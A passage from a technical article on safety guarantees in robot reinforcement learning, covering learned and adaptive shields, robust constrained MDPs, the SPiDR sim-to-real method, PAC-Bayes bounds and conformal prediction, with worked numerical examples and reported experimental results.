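$$m \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures from the learned model. For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, that is about 4,240. A perfect model would need only a quarter as many, because the formula reserves half the permitted error for mistakes in the model.

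The theorem also requires the model to be very accurate in every state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted and true probability distributions differ, must not exceed $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ for a lookahead of $n$ steps. With $n = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the predicted probability of any event at the next step can be wrong by at most 0.08 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and say it may hold only after the robot has explored the whole state space thoroughly, but that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. The backup policy must also have finished learning before it can keep the robot safe.

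The guarantee therefore starts late, and the robot explores without it while the model is still learning. In a simulated navigation task, the method had about 9,400 violations in the first million frames of training. A comparable learner that used an adjustable penalty instead of a shield had about 25,000 and received slightly more reward. These results show that an imperfect model can prevent many accidents.

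### A proof with unknown numbers

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield whose guarantee holds from the first step. The shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as measurements arrive. An engineer writes a model with symbols for the unknown numbers and, with the help of a theorem prover, proves that the shield is safe for all values within stated bounds. While the system runs, a program only has to tighten those bounds.

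One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The driver commands an acceleration $u$, but the real acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ is an upper bound on $\varphi$, the train can always brake at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$. A train at position $x$ with speed $v$ is therefore safe if

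$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})} \leq e$$

A shield for a train moving at 20 m/s with $B = 1$ m/s² has to allow 500 metres for stopping if the engineer knows only that $\theta$ is at least 0.5 and $\varphi$ is at most 0.1. If later measurements raise the lower bound on $\theta$ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on $\varphi$ to 0.05, the shield needs to allow only 235 metres.

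This largely avoids the circularity, because the train can collect useful data without doing anything risky. Measurements from gentle acceleration can also be used to predict how well the train will brake hard, since the same $\theta$ and $\varphi$ apply to both. Methods that count transitions can't use data about one action to learn about another. The initial bounds must be true, and tight enough to leave the train at least one safe action.

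Every new bound might be wrong because of measurement noise, so it uses up part of a total error budget $\varepsilon$. Once the budget runs out, the program stops updating the bounds, but the shield keeps using the latest ones. Feng and colleagues proved that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the initial bounds are true and the model has the right form. This probability covers both the data and the run, because under the theorem's assumptions only measurement noise can cause a failure.

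The program must choose which measurements to combine without looking at their values. If each of ten independent measurements gives a bound with a 1% chance of being wrong, keeping only the most favourable bound raises the chance of an error to 9.6%. For a similar reason, the program never uses the same measurement in more than one control step.

The shielded learners had no crashes during or after training in any of the four case studies. The table shows three of these studies, with a version of the shield that never updated its bounds.

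| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with the fixed shield | Return with the adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The fixed shield did not learn where the bridge was, so the robot could not cross. All these tests used simulations that matched the assumed models. On a real railway, wet leaves might make the brakes lose grip abruptly above a certain force. The formula $\theta u + \varphi$ cannot represent this abrupt change, so the proof would not apply, however many measurements the train had taken.

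### Whether simulated samples can replace real ones

Samples from a simulator give ranges for the simulator's probabilities. Suppose the quadruped slips on 2% of steps in simulation and 10% in reality. A million simulated steps give a 99% range of about 1.8% to 2.2%, which excludes the real 10%. More simulated steps narrow the range, which makes the shield less cautious but doesn't correct the error.

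Simulated samples are enough only if the engineer also has a reliable limit on the simulator's error, and that limit must come from outside the simulator. If no real transition probability differs from the simulated one by more than 3 percentage points, adding 0.03 to every margin restores the guarantee.

An engineer can still use real data to set the shield's ranges while training the policy in the simulator. The robust shield's theorem covers every policy that obeys the shield, so a policy trained in a poor simulator may be slow or clumsy in the real room, but its failure probability stays within the limit as long as the ranges remain correct. If someone polishes the floor after the robot has collected its data, the ranges may be wrong, and the robot would need new measurements.

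## Training for safety across many simulated worlds

A robust shield needs measurements from the real system, and collecting them can be too dangerous or expensive. Engineers can instead build safety into the training and deploy the policy without any real-world training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. They usually prepare the policy with domain randomisation, but to guarantee safety, the training must also allow for how the real world differs from all the simulated ones.

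### Limiting the average cost

Domain randomisation starts from physical quantities that the engineer is unsure of, such as the friction of the floor or the mass of the robot. Let $\xi$ stand for one choice of all these values. The training program draws many such choices from a distribution $\mu$, builds a simulated world from each, and trains a single policy in all of them. With a safety limit, the problem becomes

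$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \leq d$$

where $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the expected return and the expected discounted cost in world $\xi$. This needs few changes to ordinary training software, and a graphics processor can run thousands of the worlds in parallel.

A policy can have a low average cost across simulated worlds and still always fail in one of them. If one simulated floor in ten is slippery and all the cost arises there, a policy that meets a limit of 0.1 on average cost can have an expected cost of 1 on a slippery real floor.

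More variety in the training simulations does not necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car broke its safety limit in the test simulator every time. The test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulator left out, and varying the throttle setting could not reproduce them.

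### Limiting the cost in the worst world

A stricter approach applies the limit to every world in a set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C_P(\pi) \leq d$$

This is a robust constrained MDP. If the real dynamics are in the set, any policy that meets the constraint also keeps its expected cost within $d$ in the real world.

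Finding a good policy is much harder in a robust constrained MDP than in an ordinary one, because the worst world for the reward can differ from the worst world for the cost. For example, thick carpet may slow the quadruped down most, while a polished floor causes the most collisions. The standard method for constrained MDPs multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight during training. In a single known world, this gives an ordinary MDP for each weight. When the worst worlds for the reward and the cost differ, there is no single world in which to solve the combined problem. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that the worst world also changes with the policy, and that robust value iteration cannot find the best policy even for a fixed weight.

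Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved with a two-state example that sometimes no weight leads to the right policy, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In a version adapted to our quadruped, the robot earns a point for every step on patrol and must spend at least 10% of its steps at a charger. While on patrol, it can carry on or try to dock. Docking works with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step at the charger the robot returns to its patrol. The worst case for charging is a probability of 0.25, and the worst case for patrolling is 0.75.

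| How often the robot tries to dock | Steps charging, worst case | Steps patrolling, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% |
| On 44% of patrol steps | 10% | 75% |
| On every patrol step | 20% | 57% |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the limit. If training replaces the limit with a bonus for each step of charging, no bonus makes this policy the best. With a bonus below about 2.1 points, the best policy is never to dock, and with a larger bonus it is always to try docking. At the bonus where these two tie, both still score higher than the middle policy. If the docking probability were known exactly, the two percentages in each row would add up to 100%. A bonus of 1 would then make all three policies equally good, so training could reach the middle one.

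Ma and colleagues' algorithm works directly with the reward and the constraint, without weights. In a grid world, it met the worst-case limit, which a non-robust version could violate. They also tested it on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley.

A general algorithm that always finds a near-optimal policy efficiently is probably out of reach. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) showed that training with a weight can get stuck even with only two possible worlds, because a change that improves the reward in one raises the cost in the other. The paper proposed an algorithm to avoid this, but an erratum has withdrawn the algorithm's main guarantee. The erratum reports that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time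 that stays manageable as the problem grows. The problem is NP-hard even if the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest, as it was for the robust shields in the previous section.

The problem is computationally hard even without a safety limit if the uncertainties are linked. For example, the same unknown friction affects every step on a floor, so an adversary cannot choose it separately for each step. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard with just two possible worlds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that even calculating a given policy's worst-case return can be computationally hard.

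### Adding the simulator's error to the cost

SPiDR, the method As and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, keeps the average over simulated worlds but makes the cost more pessimistic. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \leq \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[D_W(\hat{p}_{\xi}, p^{\star})(s,a)\right]$$

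The first term is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next states predicted by the simulated dynamics $\hat p_\xi$ and those produced by the real dynamics $p^\star$. It is the average distance we would have to move the simulated outcomes to match the real ones. In the earlier example, where the simulated foot lands one millimetre off, this distance is one millimetre instead of a 100% mismatch. The inner average covers the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, with later steps discounted. The constant $L_C$ is the most the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

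Suppose that moving the quadruped by a centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 0.05, the discount factor is 0.99, and the simulator is wrong by an average of 0.1 centimetres per step. The second term is then $99 \times 0.05 \times 0.1$, or about 0.5. To guarantee a real cost of at most 1, the policy's simulated cost must be below about 0.5.

A policy can reduce the second term by avoiding situations where the simulator is inaccurate. SPiDR therefore adds the error to the cost of each step:

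$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, \max_{\xi} D_W(\hat{p}_{\xi}, p^{\star})(s,a)$$

A coefficient of $\kappa = \gamma L_C$ is large enough, because summing the discounted penalties over a run already gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The $\kappa$ used by As and colleagues also includes that factor, which makes the constraint stricter than the bound requires.

They prove that any solution of this penalised problem has an expected discounted cost of at most $d$ in the real world. The penalty uses the largest error of any simulated world, so for every policy the penalised cost in simulation is at least as high as the real cost. A policy that keeps the penalised cost within $d$ therefore keeps the real cost within $d$ too.

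In the earlier example of the bold and careful actions, both risks were 5 percentage points too low in the simulated worlds. Adding a penalty equal to that error raises the risk to 60% for the bold action and 55% for the careful one, so training now chooses the careful action, which meets the 55% limit. With a penalty twice as large, neither action would meet the limit, and training would find no safe policy.

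The theorem limits an average over runs, so a single run can still exceed $d$. It also requires a finite $L_C$, which is not always realistic near furniture. If the motion is deterministic and each step in contact has a cost of 1, a difference of a millimetre can turn a clean pass into a collision, and no finite $L_C$ can bound the resulting jump in cost.

### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

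Nobody can calculate this penalty before deployment, because $L_C$ and $D_W$ both depend on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulated worlds. From the same state and action, $n$ worlds each predict a next state, and the program adds up the variances of the predictions:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\left(s'_{1,j}, \ldots, s'_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the next state in world $i$, such as the robot's position or the angle of one joint. Suppose four worlds predict that a stride on the rug will carry the quadruped 28, 30, 30 and 32 centimetres, which gives a variance of 2 square centimetres. On bare floor, the predictions might be 29.9, 30, 30 and 30.1 centimetres, with a variance of 0.005 square centimetres.

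At each step of training, the algorithm does the following:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulated world produces the next state, the reward and the cost.
2. The other $n$ worlds simulate the same action from the same starting state.
3. The program calculates the disagreement $v$ and records the cost as $c + \lambda v$.
4. The run continues from the next state in the main world.

Any method for constrained MDPs can then train the policy on the recorded data. With $\lambda = 0.05$, each stride on the rug adds 0.1 to the cost and each stride on the bare floor adds 0.00025. If the total cost is limited to 1 and we ignore discounting, ten strides on the rug reach the limit, so training favours walking round it.

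The theorem holds for this version only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as the true penalty. As and colleagues support this with a second theorem, which states that with a chosen confidence

$$\max_{\xi} D_W(\hat{p}_{\xi}, p^{\star})(s,a) \leq k_1\, v(s,a) + k_2\, \varepsilon + \rho(n)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real dynamics and the average of the simulated ones. Neither $k_1$ nor $k_2$ depends on this disagreement, and $\rho(n)$ accounts for the limited number of simulated worlds. Adding worlds shrinks $\rho(n)$ but leaves the $\varepsilon$ term unchanged.

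That term matters when all the worlds share an error. Suppose the real rug can slide but none of the simulated rugs can. The simulated worlds may then predict almost the same outcome for a stride on the rug, so the penalty is tiny and moderately increasing $\lambda$ barely changes it. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small, and the divergence is infinite if something happens in reality that never happens in any simulated world.

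The variance also shrinks faster than the predictions' typical distance from their average. If that distance falls tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold, so a weight that is adequate for large errors can be too low for small ones. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the predictions never come closer together than some minimum distance.

The bound is also far too loose for the ensembles used in practice. With eight worlds and 95% confidence, $\rho(n)$ is more than twice the largest distance between any two states, even if only two next states are possible. The true error can never exceed that distance, so the bound provides no information. Evidence that $\lambda v$ is large enough has to come from experiments.

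In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues compared the weighted disagreement with the actual difference in cost between the training and test simulators. The disagreement was larger than the cost difference in every task, though only barely for a walking humanoid. An engineer cannot make this comparison with a real robot before deployment.

As and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ partly by trial on the real system. They first pick a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost, then deploy a policy trained with the highest value in that range. If that policy is safe, they lower $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is safe if the starting value is high enough, but an engineer must judge this from prior knowledge of the simulator. The later steps use real data to improve performance, so they are no longer zero-shot.

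### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

To test SPiDR, As and colleagues ran each policy five times on a small remote-controlled car and ten times on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal among three obstacles. It incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for hitting an obstacle, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The Go1 had to follow walking commands and incurred a cost of 1 for each time step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

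On the real machines, SPiDR met both limits, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation broke them by a wide margin despite meeting them in simulation. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the bolder domain-randomised policies tended to overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward compared with simulation. Training the Go1 with PPO instead of SAC produced the same pattern of safety results.

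The researchers tried a simpler remedy on the car, lowering the cost limit used in training first to 7.5 and then to 0, but the real car still exceeded the original limit. With the limit at 0, the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower limit requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

They also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman that gives more weight to bad outcomes when estimating future reward and cost. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. But RAMU was trained in a single simulated world with default settings, following its published version. As and colleagues suggest that it might transfer better with domain randomisation, so the result does not show that its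 treatment of risk caused the falls. On the simulated benchmark for which Queeney and Benosman reported good results, the two methods performed about equally well.

SPiDR needs little extra computation. In simulated tests with a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid, the researchers varied the ensemble from 1 to 128 worlds. Eight or more worlds were enough to meet the safety limit in all three tasks, and using up to 32 made training only slightly slower. The method also worked for balancing a pole from camera images, using a penalty computed from the simulator's true state. Training for that task took 33 minutes instead of 30.

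These trials are good evidence that a suitable $\lambda$ can keep both machines within their limits. The selection procedure used the real machines, so the trials are weaker evidence that an engineer could have found that value beforehand.

### Training with disturbed actions

Disturbing a policy's actions during training can also prepare it for unknown dynamics. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first train a "guide" policy to move around safely in a simulator while random noise or an adversary alters its commands. In the target environment, the guide protects a second policy that is still learning the task, taking over for the rest of a run as soon as a cost occurs.

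They prove that the guide will be safe in the target environment if it is safe under all dynamics within some distance $\delta$ of the simulator's. This distance must be large enough to include the target's dynamics, and nobody knows how large that is before seeing the target. More noise should make the guide safe over a larger distance, but a formula relating noise to distance exists only in special cases.

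Zubia and colleagues tested the guides in simulation, varying the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. The table shows the cost under the worst combination of mass and friction for guides trained with different amounts of random noise.

| Weight of the noise | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
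| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

Noise sometimes greatly reduced the worst-case cost, but these guides met the limit only in the simplest task, and more noise was not always better. The figures come from one batch of guides, so they do not show which amount of noise is best. A robust guide can also be a poor teacher. For example, a guide that stands still is perfectly safe but teaches the learner nothing.

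### Training on a simpler model

For some machines, engineers can calculate how much safety a policy loses when it moves from a simple model to a full one. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) considers systems such as a drone, whose tilt determines its sideways acceleration. In the training model, the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, but in the full model a separate controller has to turn the drone, so its actual tilt lags behind the command.

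If the policy fails with probability at most $\delta$ in the simple model, the full system stays safe throughout a run with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, and $D$ is an upper bound on the total change in the commanded tilt over the run. $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ measures how much error each change of command adds. $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's next position and speed.

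Suppose $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.01$ per degree, $e_0 = 0$ and $\beta D = 1$ degree. If the controller halves the error at each step, the drone is safe with probability at least 95.5%. If it removes only a tenth of the error at each step, the guarantee falls to 87.5%. A designer can compensate by training with a smaller $\delta$.

The formula assumes that the simple model describes exactly how the drone moves at a given tilt, so it doesn't account for unmodelled wind or a wrong mass. The motion must also be somewhat random, because $L$ uses total variation distance, and without randomness even a tiny tilt error counts as a complete mismatch.

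Rabiei and colleagues tested many controller settings in simulation, each from 100 starting positions. The drone left the safe area only with controllers that responded slowly and let the tilt oscillate. The equations of motion they give contain no random disturbance, so the result supports the general trend but does not test the formula.

### Becoming less cautious after deployment

A policy that has to work in every simulated world may be needlessly cautious in the one it actually meets. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, therefore let the robot estimate which world it is in. A neural network summarises the robot's recent experience in a short list of numbers, and the policy uses this summary to choose its actions. After $N$ real observations, the expected cost is at most

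$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N)$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error in the summary and $L_c$ measures how strongly that error affects the cost.

To offset the extra term, the robot starts out cautious. Its critic learns the whole distribution of possible costs instead of just the average, and the robot at first chooses actions using only the worst part of that distribution. As the estimate improves, it uses more of the distribution. The theorem guarantees safety only if this caution lowers the cost by at least as much as the estimation error raises it. Han and Feng calculate the required caution from simulations, so it can be wrong if real errors behave differently. Their proof that a safe setting exists applies only once the robot has collected enough real observations, so it does not cover the robot's first moments in the real world.

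They compared the method with SPiDR and others on a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding vases and hazard zones, with a cost limit of 10.

| Training method | Cost in training | Cost in new worlds | Reward in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated world | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91.4 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial observations | 9.8 | 24.1 | 12.9 |
| SPiDR | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43.4 |
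| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |

All five methods met the limit in training, but only Han and Feng's met it in the new worlds. SPiDR came close, sometimes by making the robot stop altogether. In a simulated driving task with a limit of 20, Han and Feng's method reached 16.8, SPiDR 18.5 and domain randomisation 21.6.

Han and Feng's theory assumes that the real world comes from the training distribution, but they drew these test worlds from outside it. The low costs in these tests are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them. The method also assumes that the world stays the same after deployment, so the robot could be unsafe if the pavement suddenly changed from dry to icy just after it had become less cautious.

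## Statistical bounds for environments never seen in training

A quadruped that has crossed 95 of 100 furnished rooms without a collision will probably succeed in most similar rooms. Generalisation bounds turn this expectation into a guaranteed success rate. They assume that the new rooms come from the same source as the old ones, but they don't require a limit on the simulator's error or a list of what might go wrong.

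Let $E$ stand for an environment, here a room with its furniture, lighting and starting position. Each room is an independent draw from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which the engineer does not need to know. A policy $\pi$ gets a score $S_E(\pi)$ between 0 and 1 in each room, such as 1 for a crossing without contact and 0 otherwise. The engineer wants to know the average score over all the rooms the robot might meet:

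$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[S_E(\pi)\right]$$

The average over $N$ sampled rooms is a fair estimate only if those rooms were not used to choose the policy. The CoinRun agents described earlier, for example, did far better on a small set of training levels than on new ones.

### Testing a finished policy in fresh rooms

The simplest remedy is to freeze the trained policy and test it once in each of $N$ new rooms. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson method from the section on estimated dynamics gives a lower limit on the true success rate. This limit is weak when $N$ is small. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials put the lower end of a 95% confidence interval at 83.2%. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each.

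*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50. At 95% confidence, the true success rates were at least 64.1% and 3.5%. These bounds are slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson bounds because the method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes.

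These limits apply to one table with varied starting conditions. A limit for kitchens in general would require a sample of kitchens. For the same reason, if a quadruped crosses each of ten rooms 100 times, the 1,000 trials are a sample of only ten rooms.

The trials must also be independent and take place under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of trials and the choice of starting conditions beforehand. Testing until the results look good breaks these rules, as does letting the light change at sunset. Sequential tests allow early stopping by accounting for it in the calculation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them to scores that record more than success or failure.

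If an engineer tests several policies in the same rooms and keeps the best, its measured rate tends to be too high, as it was for the policies selected in a simulator. Choosing among 50 policies therefore requires a bound that holds for all 50 at once.

For one fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$ from the measured rate, which is 15 percentage points for $N = 100$ rooms and 99% confidence. Dividing the permitted error $\delta$ among 50 policies replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln 50 + \ln(1/\delta)$, which raises the deduction to 21 points. This approach fails for a neural network, which has infinitely many possible weight settings.

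### PAC-Bayes control

PAC-Bayes bounds solve this problem by using probability distributions over policies. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots as follows:

1. Before looking at any of the training rooms, the engineer chooses a prior $P_0$, a distribution over policies that gives more weight to those likely to work.
2. The program trains in $N$ rooms and chooses a second distribution $P$, called the posterior. It can be any distribution, and need not come from Bayes' rule.
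3. At the start of each run, the robot picks a policy at random from the posterior.

Let $\hat{S}_N(P)$ be the average score in the training rooms and $S(P)$ the average score in new rooms, both also averaged over policies from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training rooms,

$$S(P) \geq \hat{S}_N(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

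The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. If the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies and training selects one, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or 3.9, the same term as in the previous calculation. If training spreads the posterior evenly over five of them, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The term $\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)$ accounts for the risk that the sampled rooms are unrepresentative. The sum of the two terms is divided by $2N$, so the whole deduction shrinks as the sample grows.

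With $\delta = 0.01$ and a divergence of 5, the calculation for 100 rooms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5 + \ln(20/0.01)}{200}} = \sqrt{\frac{5 + 7.6}{200}} \approx 0.25$$

For 1,000 rooms, the deduction is about 0.08. A posterior that scores 95% in training therefore has a guaranteed average of about 70% after 100 rooms and 87% after 1,000.

The bound holds for every posterior because the only random event is the draw of the rooms, which happens before the program chooses a posterior. For any single policy, a large gap between its sample score and its true score is exponentially unlikely. The proof assigns each policy a number that grows exponentially with this gap and averages at most $2\sqrt{N}$ over all possible samples. The prior does not depend on the sample, so if this number is first averaged over the prior, its average over samples is still at most $2\sqrt{N}$. By Markov's inequality, the prior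 average exceeds $2\sqrt{N}/\delta$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

In all other samples, every posterior satisfies the bound. Training could still favour policies that were lucky in those rooms, but if the prior gives such policies little probability, the posterior must move far from the prior to concentrate on them. The divergence then grows enough to cover the gap between their performance in those rooms and in new ones. An engineer who chose the prior after seeing the results could set the divergence to zero and claim a guarantee that does not hold.

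Majumdar and colleagues use the square-root formula as the training objective, so training favours a more specialised posterior only if the gain in score outweighs the larger deduction. They calculate the final guarantee with a tighter formula, which helps most when the score is high. With a perfect training score in 1,000 rooms and a divergence of 5, the tighter formula guarantees a score of 98.6%, compared with 92% from the square-root formula.

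### What the average covers

The guaranteed figure is an average over rooms and over policies from the posterior, so it does not guarantee success in any particular room. A guarantee of 90% is also consistent with a posterior in which one policy in ten always fails. The guarantee no longer applies if the engineer deploys only the most probable policy, but a random choice of controller is hard to justify in a safety-critical machine. Majumdar and colleagues list deterministic policies as future work.

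The score also covers a fixed length of time, so if each training run lasts five seconds, the guarantee does not cover a collision in the sixth.

### Experiments with vehicles, grippers and a drone

In the first test, a simulated vehicle drove at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders, using a depth sensor with 20 rays. The program chose a distribution over 50 simple steering rules. The researchers then estimated the true success rate from 100,000 new environments.

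| Training environments | Guaranteed success, 99% confidence | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The extra environments hardly improved the driving, but they brought the guarantee much closer to the true rate. By comparison, a single fixed policy that succeeded in 91 of 100 fresh environments would have a 99% lower confidence limit of about 82%, almost the same as in the first row. That held-out test would need 100 environments in addition to those used for training, whereas PAC-Bayes used the same 100 to train the policy and compute the guarantee.

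A more flexible policy with ten adjustable numbers succeeded in 92.5% of new environments after training in 100, but its guarantee was only 77.6%. This gap is wider for neural networks. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same spread. If training moves each weight by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 50, and the deduction for 1,000 rooms is 17 percentage points. Moving each weight by a full standard deviation raises the divergence to 5,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

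Majumdar and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a network to make a simulated arm pick up objects, using 2,000 objects. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the divergence term lifted about 78%, so the term also seems to have reduced overfitting.

The hardware test used a 75-gram drone that flew at 2 metres per second for five seconds between large cylinders. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, it had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Those flights alone show with 95% confidence only that the rate is above about 72%, so they are consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it. The theorem covers new environments drawn from the simulator's distribution, which did not include the real net and cylinders. The researchers also removed much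 of the sim-to-real gap by fitting the simulator to the drone's measured motion and by calculating depth readings from motion-capture data, because the drone had no obstacle sensor.

### Better priors

A prior close to the final posterior keeps the divergence small. The engineer can train a prior on one set of rooms and calculate the bound on a second, independent set. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) calls such data-dependent priors a major advantage of the approach, because the bound can benefit from earlier tasks. Hsu and colleagues train the prior in simulation and combine the bound with a learned shield, as the next section describes.

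*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that PAC-Bayes is most useful when there are very many possible policies but the good ones lie close together. A concentrated posterior then adds only a small penalty to the bound. The survey also warns that the basic theorem needs bounded scores and independent data. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so Majumdar and colleagues treat each whole run in a new room as one data point.

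### Limiting the share of bad environments

An engineer may care less about a policy's average performance than about how many environments are dangerous. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) bounds the probability that a policy's performance in a new environment falls below a stated level.

The method trains a policy on one set of environments and evaluates it on a separate verification set. In one example, a drone must reach a target without crashing in weather that varies from flight to flight. The program uses many simulated flights in each verification environment to estimate ranges for the transition probabilities, much as in the robust shields described earlier, and calculates a lower limit on the drone's probability of success there. The lowest of these limits is the guaranteed level.

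With 300 verification environments, the guaranteed success probability was 0.71. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would fall below it, and the measured share was 0.3%. The limit would have been about 1.5% if the performance in each environment had been known exactly, but it also has to allow for some of the 300 estimates being wrong. Ignoring the five worst environments gives a higher guaranteed success probability, but raises the limit on the share below it to 5.2%.

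This gives more information about individual environments than an average does, but it does not identify the bad ones. It also needs a lot of data. The experiments used up to a million simulated flights per environment, and collecting data with a real drone in 300 kinds of weather could take most of a year. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise combines uncertainty within each task with uncertainty about which task comes next. If none of the sampled tasks has a certified performance above the required level, the method gives no guarantee.

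*CORE-RL* (2026) keeps the average but calculates separate limits for different operating conditions, such as levels of sensor noise, and adjusts them so they all hold at once. A buyer could use these limits to decide which conditions a supplier's policy is good enough for. This takes many tests, and the experiments used 10,000 runs for each combination of policy and condition.

### Conformal prediction for new rooms

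Conformal prediction calculates how much a robot should distrust its sensors in a new room. Lin and Bansal used it to check a safety critic on random states, but here each data point is a whole room. The engineer gives each of $N$ calibration rooms an error score and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new room then satisfies

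$$\Pr\left(U_{\text{new}} \leq \hat{q}\right) \geq 1-\epsilon$$

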